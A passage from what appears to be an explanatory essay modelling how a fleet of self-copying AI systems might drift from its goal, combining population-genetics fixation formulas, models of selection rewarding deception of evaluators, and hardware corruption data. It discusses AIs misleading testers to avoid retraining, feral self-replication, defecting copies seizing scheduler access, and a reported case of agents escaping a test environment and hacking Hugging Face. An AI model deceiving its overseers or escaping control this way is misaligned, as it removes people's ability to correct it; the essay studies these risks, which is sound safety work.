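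They call an AI domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it copies itself without supervision. A domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AIs to kill. They agree with Hendrycks that feral AIs competing for computing power would be very dangerous.

Hendrycks expects competition to push breeders towards dangerous AIs whatever they would prefer. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power became safer under competition, because customers and regulators punished accidents. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of costly settlements over its security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, partly because engineers don't understand how their own systems work. But they don't think this ignorance makes selection blind, because farmers bred crops for thousands of years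 without understanding genetics. However, some of the potatoes those farmers bred turned out to be poisonous, and the operators of a fleet of AIs might not get a second chance after a similar mistake.

One objection is that an AI that understood the breeder's criteria might hide the traits the breeder wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, which makes the objection circular, because selection was supposed to explain the selfishness. For selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers ever responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

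### Domesticated or feral

In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry's commentary on the evolvable AI paper, along with a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Boudry had already made the same arguments at greater length on his blog.

Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry partly about how to classify existing systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues see such methods as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that humans chose the programming problems and therefore still decide which agents have offspring.

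Müller and his co-authors also object that Boudry assumes central control. Anyone can modify an AI whose weights are public, and a platform may keep whichever version holds its users' attention longest. Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a common plan, and differences in what breeders want make it less likely that all AIs will end up selfish in the same way. He accepts that some breeders will want harmful AIs.

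Boudry answers the objection that breeding for intelligence will erode control by arguing that decades of selection for stronger chess programs haven't made them harder to control. We find this unconvincing, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an AI copy might have access to the machines that copy it.

The reply in the journal adds that deception already emerges from training. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, calls this only the appearance of deception. A moth leaves more offspring if its wing patterns fool predators, but he thinks a deployed language model's future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Yet he also argues that laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, and he counts this as successful domestication. If that is right, behaviour during testing affects which models have successors, and a model that misleads its testers will avoid the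 retraining.

The two sides disagree less about policy. Müller and colleagues note that Boudry shares their view of uncontrolled evolution as a serious threat and disputes only how close it is. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects some AIs to go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and thinks they would be very hard to eradicate. But he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of the world. He also concedes that humans will probably have to judge AIs by their outward behaviour. Müller and colleagues don't claim that AIs are already evolving in the wild. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. Boudry thinks this principle neglects what people lose by doing without a technology.

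A reader of Boudry's second essay brought up the recent incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape their operators' control, but by itself it doesn't show Darwinian evolution, which would also require the agents to make copies that inherit differences affecting how well they spread.

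### Redesign in place of random mutation

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, humans decide which programs to keep, but an AI writes the candidates. Harris's model describes this division of labour.

Fisher proved in 1930 that, without mutation, selection can never lower a population's average fitness. Rare small mutations change this result only slightly, but an AI redesigning its successor can make far more drastic changes. A lineage is also very unlikely to return to an earlier program, because the number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte has more than two trillion digits.

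Harris's tree of programs therefore runs one way, from each program to the successors it might design. The programs determine Q_nm, the probability that program m, if it designs a successor, designs program n. Humans set the fitness f_m, which is the amount of computing resources they give to m's descendants.

A program's immediate fitness doesn't settle whether its descendants will last, because they may be much better or worse than it is. Harris measures long-run success with the *lineage exponent*. If one copy of program n has Z_n(s) descendants after s generations, the lineage exponent is

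g_n = limit of Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s grows without bound

This is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies in each generation, over the long run. If a lineage has a higher exponent than the rest of the population, its share approaches 100 percent, however badly it started. (In some trees the growth keeps fluctuating and the limit doesn't exist, so Harris also defines upper and lower versions.)

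### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose the original program has a fitness of 1 and designs two successors, A and B, with equal probability. A has a fitness of 4 but is bad at design, so all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of only 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Here is what happens if we start with 1,000 copies of the original:

| Generation | A and its descendants | B and its descendants | Average fitness |
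|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 500 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 128,000 | 1.98 |

In a fleet of fixed size, each line would have fewer copies but the same share. After one round of selection, A's line outnumbers B's by four to one. But A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's line eventually takes over. Average fitness halves between the first and second generations and never gets back to 2.5. The humans gave A four times as much computing power as B, but they could spend it only on successors that A designed.

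Harris gives an even simpler example, in which each program designs exactly one successor. If every successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall to zero, because the humans never have an alternative to choose.

To prevent this, Harris introduces *η-locking*, a condition that every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. Suppose η is 10 percent in the example above. The 1,000 originals then produce 100 locked copies of themselves, 450 copies of A and 450 of B. The copies of A have 1,800 successors, of which 180 are locked copies of A. The locked copies of A quadruple in number in every later generation, and make up 8 percent of the population in generation 2, 70 percent in generation 5 and 99 percent in generation 10.

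Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, locking makes average fitness converge to the highest value that any line of descent can reach or approach. Under a weaker condition, where every program has a fixed chance of producing some successor at least as fit as itself, the average can keep fluctuating. Without an upper limit, unfit programs can repeatedly make up a large share of the population even with locking.

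Breeders need accurate copying, because otherwise they can lose the best design they have found. But accurate copying also helps a defecting variant take over if that variant has the highest fitness.

### Rewarding deception by accident

Harris next supposes that fitness has two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators:

f = f_C + f_D

The two parts vary independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts rise to their maximum. Suppose capability can earn a program up to 10 units of computing resource and deception up to 2 more. Average fitness then approaches 12. Honest programs can earn at most 10, so few of the programs can still be honest.

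So breeders get the traits they reward, which may not be the traits they want. Harris's result also weakens the charge of circularity, because the programs in the model don't need selfish intentions. If some of them happen to produce misleading output that earns extra resources, and their descendants inherit the tendency, deception will spread. But Boudry and Friederich expect developers to stop deception by noticing it and responding, which the evaluators in Harris's model never do.

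Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that programs gain nothing by fooling people. The programs might still find ways to score well without doing what the test's designers intended. For example, the token charge in Pilgrim and colleagues' market was completely automatic, but it led to less accurate answers.

Harris acknowledges that the model is extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions, merge their code or adapt their designs to what humans do. The model also tracks expected numbers of descendants, so a promising variant can't disappear by chance while it is still rare. The main results describe what happens as time goes to infinity and don't show whether convergence takes weeks or billions of years. High average fitness also doesn't guarantee safety, because a single very bad program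 might cause a catastrophe.

### Simulated evaluators

The simulations in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) include evaluators who respond. Each "model" is a set of "beliefs" rather than an actual AI system, and each belief has two numbers, one for its true value to the world and one for how good it looks in a test. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its true value is negative but it looks good. The correlation between the two numbers, ρ, represents how well evaluators can tell good beliefs from bad ones. In each generation, models that score better on the test are more likely to become parents.

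In the simplest version, children were exact copies of their parents, and Eicher ran each setting 50 times. When ρ was 0, about 35 percent of beliefs were deceptive at the end, compared with an expected 25 percent at the start. When ρ was 1, none were. Stronger selection barely changed the final share, but deceptive beliefs became fixed or disappeared sooner, and at the strong setting the population became fixed almost at once. Even at a ρ of 0.8, some deceptive beliefs became fixed. A model passed on all its beliefs together, so a deceptive belief could spread along with good ones.

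In another version, a tenth of the beliefs came from a group that Eicher had designed to be deceptive, and the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32 percent. Comparing these figures exaggerates the effect of selection, because some beliefs from the group meant to be neutral also met the definition of deceptive from the start.

Eicher then compared six changes with a baseline:

| Change | Main effects |
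|---|---|
| Mutation, which randomly swaps some beliefs for others | Test score up 0.150 |
| Test questions that overlap with one another | Test score up 0.137, with rapid fixation |
| Test questions chosen for coverage | No significant change in test score |
| Test questions updated to target common deceptive beliefs | True value down 0.060 |
| Evaluators who improve over time (rising ρ) | Test score down 0.101, deceptive share down 4.4 percentage points |
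| Mutation, updated questions and improving evaluators together | True value up 0.122, deceptive share down 8.7 percentage points, no significant change in test score |

For scale, average final scores under strong selection in an earlier set of runs ranged from about 0.70 to 0.99. On its own, updating the questions did harm, perhaps because it disrupted the population before the models could adapt. Combining all three measures worked best, but Eicher didn't test them in pairs, so we don't know whether all three are necessary. The test score changed by −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the paper's conclusion lists it among the significant improvements.

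These simulations treat beliefs as separate items that add up, and all the evaluators are alike. Mutation is also far more common in them than in the reference fleet, which is closer to Eicher's simplest version, where copying is exact. The outcome in that version depended heavily on which beliefs were present at the start. If the fleet's original AI has a deceptive tendency that its testers missed, all trillion copies will have it, and the scheduler can't select against it because there is no honest copy to choose instead.

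## When a defecting variant takes over

In the reference case, a new defecting variant appears about once every 270,000 years. How long the original goal lasts depends on how often such variants arise and on the chance that any one of them spreads to the whole fleet.

### One copy's chance of filling the fleet

J. B. S. Haldane, another founder of population genetics, worked out this chance for favoured variants in 1927. Let P be the chance that a new variant's line never dies out. The line dies out only if the line of every immediate successor does too. With random draws in a large fleet, the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s, which gives

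1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

When s is small, P is small too, and the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)P + P²/2. Solving for P gives about 2s, so a variant with an advantage of 0.001 has roughly one chance in 500.

Haldane's argument treats the population as infinite, as *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013) points out, and it has nothing to say about disfavoured variants. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, removed both limits. He treated a variant's share, x, as a quantity that takes a small random step each generation, with mean M and variance V. For a variant that starts at share p,

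P = (integral of G from 0 to p) / (integral of G from 0 to 1), where G(x) = exp(−∫ (2M/V) dx)

In the fleet, selection gives the step a mean of s × x(1 − x), and drift gives it a variance of x(1 − x)/N. The ratio 2M/V is then 2Ns, and G is e^(−2Nsx). A new variant starts at a share of 1/N, so

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

*Diffusion approximations in population genetics and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (2021) gives the formula in this form, which suits haploid organisms, those with one copy of each gene. Kimura's own example has 4Ns because it concerns organisms with two. The formula gives these chances for one new variant:

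| Population size (N) | s = +0.001 | s = 0 | s = −0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.0023 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0001 | 4 × 10^-12 |
| 10^12 | 0.0020 | 10^-12 | about 10^(−869 million) |

Among 100 copies, selection hardly matters. As the fleet grows, a favoured variant's chance of taking over levels off at 2s, because a line of several thousand copies is already safe from dying out randomly. A neutral variant's chance is 1/N, and a disfavoured variant's shrinks exponentially with N. In the reference case, the disfavoured variant's chance includes a factor of e^(−2 × 10^9).

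The figure for a disfavoured variant is so extreme because the variant has to grow from one copy to a trillion by luck, while leaving on average slightly too few successors to maintain its numbers. In a large fleet, its chance of ever reaching 1,000 copies is about 1 in 3,200, so roughly one of the 3,650 variants that arise in a billion years would get that far. Its chance of reaching 10,000 is about 4 in a trillion. The takeover figure also assumes, as *From Bad to Good* notes, that the line doesn't change again on the way. A second error could turn a disfavoured line into a favoured one.

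Simulations and proofs suggest that 2s is a good approximation for a trillion copies if s is small. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested it on a simulated population of 250,000, introducing a single favoured variant 200,000 times for each value of s. The results were close to 2s when s was small and fell below it as s grew. For larger populations, *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* cites proofs that the approximation holds as N grows, if s shrinks in proportion to N^(−b) with b between 0 and 1 but not exactly one half. The reference values fit b = 1/4. *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (2013) reports that Kimura's formula gives an upper bound on the true chance in a haploid Wright-Fisher population, so any remaining error in the formula makes takeover look more likely than it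 is.

### The wait and the sweep

The takeover rate is the number of new variants per generation times the chance that each one fixes:

takeover rate = Nu × P

*Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) traces models of this form back to 1969. The rate is about 2Nus for favoured variants and u for neutral ones, for which the population size cancels.

When s is +0.001, the reference fleet has a takeover rate of 10^-8 × 0.002, or 2 × 10^-11 a day. The first successful variant appears after about 137 million years on average. The chance that at least one appears is 0.7 percent in the first million years and 99.9 percent in the first billion.

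This assumes that every goal-changing error brings a copying advantage, which is surely too pessimistic. If one in ten did, the average wait would be 1.4 billion years, and the fleet would have about an even chance of keeping its goal for a billion years. If one in 100,000 did, the average wait would be about 14 trillion years.

The spread is quick by comparison. Each generation multiplies the ratio of defecting to original copies by 1 + s. That ratio starts at about 1/N and takes about ln(N)/s generations to reach 1, when the variant makes up half the fleet. Displacing the rest takes equally long, so a complete sweep takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. Yudkowsky uses this formula in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, where a gene with a 3 percent advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000.

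In the reference fleet the sweep takes about 55,000 generations, or 151 years. (The true average is nearer 120 years, because lines that survive have usually had a lucky start.) The variant holds less than 1 percent of the fleet for the first 63 of those 151 years and passes 99 percent in year 88, so after a hundred million years of stability, almost the whole fleet would change over in about 25 years.

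McCandlish and Stoltzfus warn that multiplying the two factors is valid only if variants are rare enough for each to fix or disappear before the next arises. This condition holds here, since the expected number of new variants during one sweep is about 0.0006. It fails if u is 10^-10, which would give the fleet 100 new variants a day. If each had an advantage of 0.001, a successful line would start about every five days, and thousands would be spreading at once. Perhaps none would reach fixation, but together they would displace the original goal.

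They also note that the method can cover any discrete event that brings a new heritable type into a population, including migration and infection. For the fleet, u could therefore include goal changes from learning or an operator's edit, if later copies inherit them.

### If the scheduler's rule keeps changing

Everything so far treats s as constant, but a scheduler's priorities might change from day to day, so a variant that did well on Monday might do badly on Tuesday. Kimura's paper covers this case too.

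Suppose a variant's daily advantage averages +0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that on a typical day it leaves about 10 percent more or 10 percent fewer successors than the original. A 10 percent gain followed by a 10 percent loss leaves it 1 percent down. So while the variant is rare, it tends to shrink by about 0.4 percent a day, even though its average advantage is slightly positive.

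The average advantage here is a tenth of its variance, a case Kimura works out as an example. Even a variant that already holds 1 percent of a very large population has only about a 3 percent chance of taking over, whereas with a steady advantage it would be practically certain to. For a single copy among a trillion, Kimura's general formula gives a chance of about 1 in 10 billion, compared with 1 in 500 for a steady advantage. The expected wait in the reference case rises from 137 million years to about 3 × 10^15 years.

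But changing the rule at random also weakens the protection against disfavoured variants. With an average of −0.001 and the same standard deviation, a single copy's chance of taking over is about 10^-14, compared with 10^(−869 million) without the random changes. Both results assume that each day's change is independent of the last. If the scheduler rewarded the same thing for a thousand years and then switched, a favoured variant would have plenty of time to take over.

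### Defectors that never take over

Steadily disfavoured variants practically never fix in a large fleet, but errors keep producing them. If s is −0.001, a new variant's line contains one copy on the first day, 0.999 on average on the second, 0.998 on the third, and so on. These add up to 1/|s|, or 1,000 copy-days, before the line dies out. With Nu new lines a day, the fleet contains Nu/|s| defecting copies on average, which is a share of

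u/|s|

This steady level is the *mutation-selection balance*, where selection removes defecting copies as fast as errors create them. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutant when deleterious effects are weak* (Jain, 2018) uses the same ratio for the average number of harmful mutations per individual in a very large asexual population.

In the reference case the share is 10^-17, or 0.00001 copies on average, so the fleet has no defecting copy more than 99.999 percent of the time. If u is 10^-10, the share is 10^-7, and the fleet always contains about 100,000 defecting copies, give or take 7,000.

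Those copies could do harm without becoming common. Suppose a million positions in the fleet carry special access, such as the ability to rewrite the scheduler, and the scheduler fills them at random. With u at 10^-10, a defecting copy would hold one of those positions about a tenth of the time. The outcome would then depend on what one copy with that access can do in a day, which fixation formulas don't describe. Even in the reference case, disfavoured variants add up to about 3.6 million copy-days of defection in a billion years.

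They could also spread without waiting for a new error if the scheduler's rule changed to give them an advantage. McCandlish and Stoltzfus explain that Fisher, Wright and Haldane thought evolution mostly worked by acting on variation already present. Suppose a new rule turns the disadvantage of 0.001 into an advantage of the same size. In a fleet with 100,000 defecting copies, about 200 of them would found lasting lines, and defecting copies would make up half the fleet after roughly 44 years. In the reference fleet, the chance that a suitable variant is present and goes on to take over is about 2 in 100 million, so the 137-million-year wait would almost certainly begin when the rule changed.

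### Master copies and effective population size

The calculations so far assume that the effective population size, Ne, equals the number of copies. If the two differ, a new variant still starts at a share of 1/N, but the strength of drift depends on Ne. Kimura's formula becomes

P = (1 − e^(−2sNe/N)) / (1 − e^(−2sNe))

A favoured variant's chance of taking over is about 2s × Ne/N, as long as Ne is much larger than 1/s. Multiplying by Nu, the rate at which new variants arise, gives a takeover rate of 2Ne × us, which doesn't depend on N if Ne stays the same. A larger fleet produces more variants, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over.

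For a fleet of constant size, Ne is roughly N divided by the variance in the number of successors per copy, which is about 1 in the Wright-Fisher model. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) compares that model, in which the whole population is replaced at once, with the Moran model, in which one member is replaced at a time. A favoured variant's chance of taking over is 2s in the Wright-Fisher model and s in the Moran model, so if the fleet's copies were replaced one by one, the wait for a takeover would be about 270 million years instead of 137 million.

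A more even scheduler has the opposite effect because it protects all copies from bad luck, including the defecting ones. Suppose it gives 90 percent of copies one successor, 5 percent none and 5 percent two. The variance is then 0.1. The general rule in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* divides 2s by the variance, so a favoured variant's chance rises to 2 percent and the wait falls to 14 million years.

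At the other extreme, the operators might make every copy in each release from a single master. One parent then has N successors and the rest have none, so the variance is about N and Ne is about 1. Ne would be about ten if ten masters contributed equally, and about a hundred if the operators used a single master every hundred days and ordinary copying in between.

When Ne is 1, the formula gives a new variant a chance of about 1/N of taking over, whether s is +0.001 or −0.001. Selection has no time to act, and any variant the master carries becomes fixed at once. If operators took a random running copy as the next day's master, the takeover rate would be u, and the average wait would be 2.7 × 10^17 years, two billion times the reference wait.

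This protection depends on the master being as reliable as the value of u implies. Operators who retrain or edit the master for every release introduce changes that aren't copying errors. If one release in 10,000 contained an unnoticed change of goal, daily releases would convert the whole fleet after about 27 years on average. Each conversion would take a day, so there would be no long sweep during which anyone might notice. If operators instead promote whichever running copy performed best, a defecting copy with the top score could go from one in a trillion to the entire fleet in one release. The formula doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when selection makes a small difference in each generation.

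Even with random choice, Ne is only an approximation. *Natural selection* calls it "a useful hack" and notes that a single value can be badly wrong for favoured variants when the population size changes. *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size* (Otto and Whitlock, 1997) calculates the chance of fixation for several patterns of population change. Growth helps new variants because every copy leaves more successors on average. In a fleet growing by 1 percent a day, a variant with an advantage of 0.001 leaves about 1.011 successors, so its chance of surviving early random loss is about 2.2 percent, eleven times the usual figure, provided the growth lasts long enough for the line to become common.

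A variant can sometimes cause that growth itself. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* studies variants that change the size of the population they live in. Suppose a defecting copy acquires enough hardware on its first day to double the fleet, and the scheduler shares that hardware equally among all copies. The defecting copy gains no advantage over the others, but its chance of leaving no successor falls from 37 percent to about 14 percent. The effect is negligible unless one copy can noticeably enlarge the fleet within a generation.

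### Changing one value at a time

Each row of the next table changes one value of the reference case. The waiting times assume that every new variant has the stated advantage. The last column gives the chance that a single variant with a disadvantage of the same size ever becomes fixed.

| Change | Average wait for a favoured takeover | Sweep | Disfavoured variant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137 million years | 151 years | 10^(−869 million) |
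| N reduced to 10^9 | 137 billion years | 113 years | 10^(−869,000) |
| u raised to 10^-10 | 5 days | 151 years | 10^(−869 million) |
| s changed to ±10^-2 | 14 million years | 15 years | 10^(−8.7 billion) |
| Generation cut to one hour, u per generation unchanged | 5.7 million years | 6 years | 10^(−869 million) |
| Ne reduced to 10^6, N unchanged | 137 trillion years | At most 151 years | 10^-877 |
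| New random master every day (Ne about 1) | 2.7 × 10^17 years | One day | 10^-12 |

The wait is inversely proportional to u, s and Ne, so a millionfold error in u makes a millionfold error in the estimated wait. The duration of the sweep grows with the logarithm of N and doesn't depend on u. If Ne grows with fleet size, a larger fleet is safer from disfavoured variants but more exposed to favoured ones, so we can't tell whether size helps or hurts until we know the sign of s.

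### Yudkowsky's slightly faster machine

The same formulas can test Yudkowsky's example, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, of a machine whose inherited fault lets it copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. The advantage is one part in 10^8.

Suppose there are a trillion machines, and an old one is scrapped whenever a new one is finished. Ns is then 10,000, so selection easily outweighs drift once the faulty machines are common. The ratio of faulty to normal machines grows from one in a trillion to equality in ln(10^12)/10^-8, or about 2.8 billion, generations. At 1,000 seconds per generation, this takes only about 88,000 years. Displacing the remaining normal machines takes about another 88,000 years.

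The fault must first survive while it is rare, which has a probability of 2 × 10^-8. On average, it would have to arise 50 million separate times before one line survived. That would take about 16 years if the fault arose at a rate of 10^-10 per machine per generation, and about 160 billion years at the reference rate of 10^-20.

Without turnover, by contrast, a faulty line barely gains on a normal one. It takes 40 generations of doubling to produce a trillion machines, and over that time the advantage puts the faulty line less than one part in a million ahead. If the machines then last indefinitely, the shares hardly change again. If each machine is instead replaced once a year, the fault would need about 2.8 billion years to reach half the population.

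So Yudkowsky is right about durable machines, but his example doesn't show that a tiny advantage is always harmless. With constant turnover, a variant with the advantage in his example could spread through the whole population in less time than modern humans have existed. The reference fleet also has constant turnover, but its generations are much longer. If a variant's advantage were 10^-8, the average wait for the first one to survive would be 14 trillion years, and it would then need about 15 million years to sweep through the fleet.

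## How often stored copies are corrupted

The reference case simply assumes a goal-changing error rate, u, of 10^-20 per copy per generation. Hardware records can help us judge how often an uncorrected error gets into something that later copies inherit, which is one part of u.

### Stray particles and defective chips

Computer memory holds each bit as a small electric charge. A *soft error* happens when a passing particle or a voltage disturbance changes the charge enough to flip the bit. The memory cell isn't damaged and works normally once the computer writes the correct value back. Data centres use memory with error-correcting codes (ECC), which store a few check bits alongside each word of data. The usual kind can correct one flipped bit in a 64-bit word and detect two.

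*Silent data corruption* is a hardware error that changes data or results without raising an alarm. The usual cause is a processor that gets certain calculations wrong under certain conditions, because of a manufacturing defect or wear. ECC offers little protection against these errors because the result is already wrong when it reaches memory.

Operators look for such processors by running programs whose answers they already know. Meta (2025) describes one set of tests, Fleetscanner, that runs during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the company's machines. Another, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds between normal work and covers the machines in days. Ripple finds 70 percent of the corruptions within 15 days, according to Meta (2022), but the rest need the slower tests.

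An operator can also check real work as it happens. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, A and B. Adding up each row of the product should give the same numbers as adding up each row of B first and then multiplying A by those sums:

(AB)1 = A(B1), where 1 is a column of ones

The second route takes much less computation than repeating the whole multiplication, and a mismatch between the two results reveals an error. But AI chips round heavily, so the results differ slightly even when the chip is working correctly. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by taking the sums inside the chip, before the final rounding.

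### What the fleets recorded

*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) reports two and a half years of memory records from Google's servers. The servers had 25,000 to 70,000 errors per megabit per billion hours of operation, roughly 40 to 110 times the rate in Finnveden's storage calculation. At the upper figure, seven-fold voting would no longer protect the whole reference fleet for a billion years. Nine-fold voting would if the errors were independent, but they were not. Only about 8 percent of the memory modules had any errors in a given year, and most errors came from lasting defects, so a few bad modules failed repeatedly.

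ECC corrected most of those errors. Meta says soft errors now cause about one fault per million devices, compared with about one per thousand for silent data corruption, though it gives no time period for either figure.

*Cores that don't count* (2021), by Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google, described "mercurial" cores, which occasionally miscalculate, and reported a few per several thousand machines. The same year, Meta reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Neither company gave exact numbers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, ran 633 test programs on more than a million processors at Alibaba over 32 months and found 3.61 faulty ones in every 10,000. Tests before the processors entered service caught 90 percent of these, and the remaining 0.35 in 10,000 turned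 up later. Some processor designs failed more than a hundred times as often as others, and newer designs were no more reliable.

AI training runs provide a different measure, corruptions per day of operation. Meta trained Llama 3, a large language model, on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) for 54 days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours for training on that scale, and *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the share due to silent corruption at 1.4 percent. At those rates, the run would have had about six silent corruptions, or one per 140,000 GPU-days. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated such events could affect its training every one to two weeks.

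Those counts include only the corruptions that somebody noticed. Lei and colleagues ran a dedicated detector on ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 81,000 GPU-days. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second because the operators removed faulty GPUs as they found them.

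Removing defective chips once is not enough, because many faults appear later. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that only a quarter of the faults had appeared in tests before deployment. Another 40 percent appeared after about a year in service. Given exactly the same work that had exposed their faults, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others only about once in a hundred million attempts. Standard test programs missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs.

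Most of these errors would spoil only a copy's answers, so later copies would not inherit them. During training, though, an error can change the weights. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but the models could still end up with different weights. *TrainSDC* adds that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. A fleet whose copies keep learning would keep facing this risk, whereas one that only duplicates finished files would avoid it after the original training.

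### One flipped bit in a finished file

A single bit could flip while a machine is copying a finished two-terabyte file, which is large enough to hold a trillion two-byte weights.

If the bit flips in main memory, ECC will usually correct it. In the two ByteDance studies, Zheng and colleagues say that memory was not the source of their silent corruptions, but Lei and colleagues traced one of theirs to a single flipped bit in GPU memory, which ECC is supposed to correct. Error correction and parity checks cover only some of a chip's hardware blocks, according to Amazon's *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*. Errors in the unprotected parts can also affect more than one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits for more than three million simulator hours, and single-bit flips were a minority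 of the resulting errors.

The machine then writes the file to a disk, which can introduce more errors. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) describes a six-month test at the physics laboratory CERN in 2007, in which 3,000 machines wrote about 97 petabytes. About 128 megabytes were permanently corrupted, in roughly 500 separate errors. At that rate, about one in a hundred two-terabyte files would contain an error.

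A checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, can catch an error that gets this far. The operators compute it for the tested original and compare it with the checksum of each new copy. The strongest checksums are cryptographic hashes. Changing a single bit of the file changes a 256-bit hash as if it had been redrawn at random from the 2^256 possibilities, so the chance that a randomly altered file has the same hash as the original is about 2^-256, or 10^-77.

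The reference fleet makes about 4 × 10^23 copies in a billion years. Even if every copy contained an error, the chance of the hash missing any of the errors would be about 3 × 10^-54. A shorter, 32-bit checksum misses about one random change in four billion, so if one new copy in a hundred had an error, about two bad copies would go undetected every day.

Finally, the fleet can compare copies with one another. This could expose a file that was corrupted after its check, or a machine whose stored hash is wrong. It works best for files that should be identical, because copies that have learned different things on the job will differ anyway, and an error could go unnoticed among the legitimate differences.

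### Errors that a longer hash would not catch

A 512-bit hash would hardly make the fleet safer, because the errors that remain don't depend on a chance match between two hashes.

Some corruption happens before anyone computes the hash. Zheng and colleagues describe training runs that continued after a silent corruption and saved damaged checkpoints, the snapshots from which training can resume. If the operators hash a damaged checkpoint and adopt it as the original, every later copy will pass the check. Comparing copies won't help either, since they will all have the same damage.

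The checking machine may also be faulty. At Alibaba, one processor's checksum instruction sometimes gave a wrong result, so a storage application kept reporting errors in good data. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) also lists a fault in the verifier as a source of false alarms, even when the arithmetic is exact. A false alarm is fairly harmless, because the fleet can make the copy again. A miscalculated hash is unlikely to approve a bad file, because it would have to match the expected 256 bits by chance.

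The dangerous faults are in the steps around the hash. A processor might report that two different numbers are equal, or check a good version of the file in memory while writing a bad one to disk. Wang and colleagues mention a machine at Meta that sometimes wrongly computed a file's size as zero, which made a database lose files. In the fleet, a similar fault might make the checking program act as if there were nothing to check.

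Software bugs can also corrupt data on healthy hardware. One alarm in Lei and colleagues' deployment came from a bug in the training program, which read invalid input and then wrote outside its allotted memory. Their detector caught the error because repeating a calculation gave a different result, so it would miss a bug that gives the same wrong result both times.

Identical machines can also fail in the same way. In about half of Alibaba's faulty processors, every core was defective, and in some of these the cores all had the same flaw in a part that they don't share. The flipped bits tended to recur at the same positions. Wang and colleagues add that companies buy processors in batches and that a whole batch may share a weakness.

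Even a small overlap in checkers' mistakes lets through far more bad copies. Suppose two machines check every copy and each wrongly approves one in a billion. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve the same bad copy once in 10^18 copies. If one mistake in a thousand has a cause that affects both machines, the rate is about one in 10^12, a million times higher. Using processors from different makers would reduce the overlap, but not if they run the same faulty checking program.

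### From hardware faults to an error rate

We can now make a rough estimate of heritable errors per copy per generation. It requires these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a copy | 2 terabytes | Chosen for illustration |
| Errors per terabyte written to disk | 0.005 | CERN's measurement from 2007 |
| GPUs running each copy | 10 | Chosen for illustration |
| Silent corruptions per GPU-day | 1.2 × 10^-5 | ByteDance's measurement during training |
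| Share of those corruptions that alter stored weights | 1 in 8 | Guess, from one memory fault among eight faulty machines |
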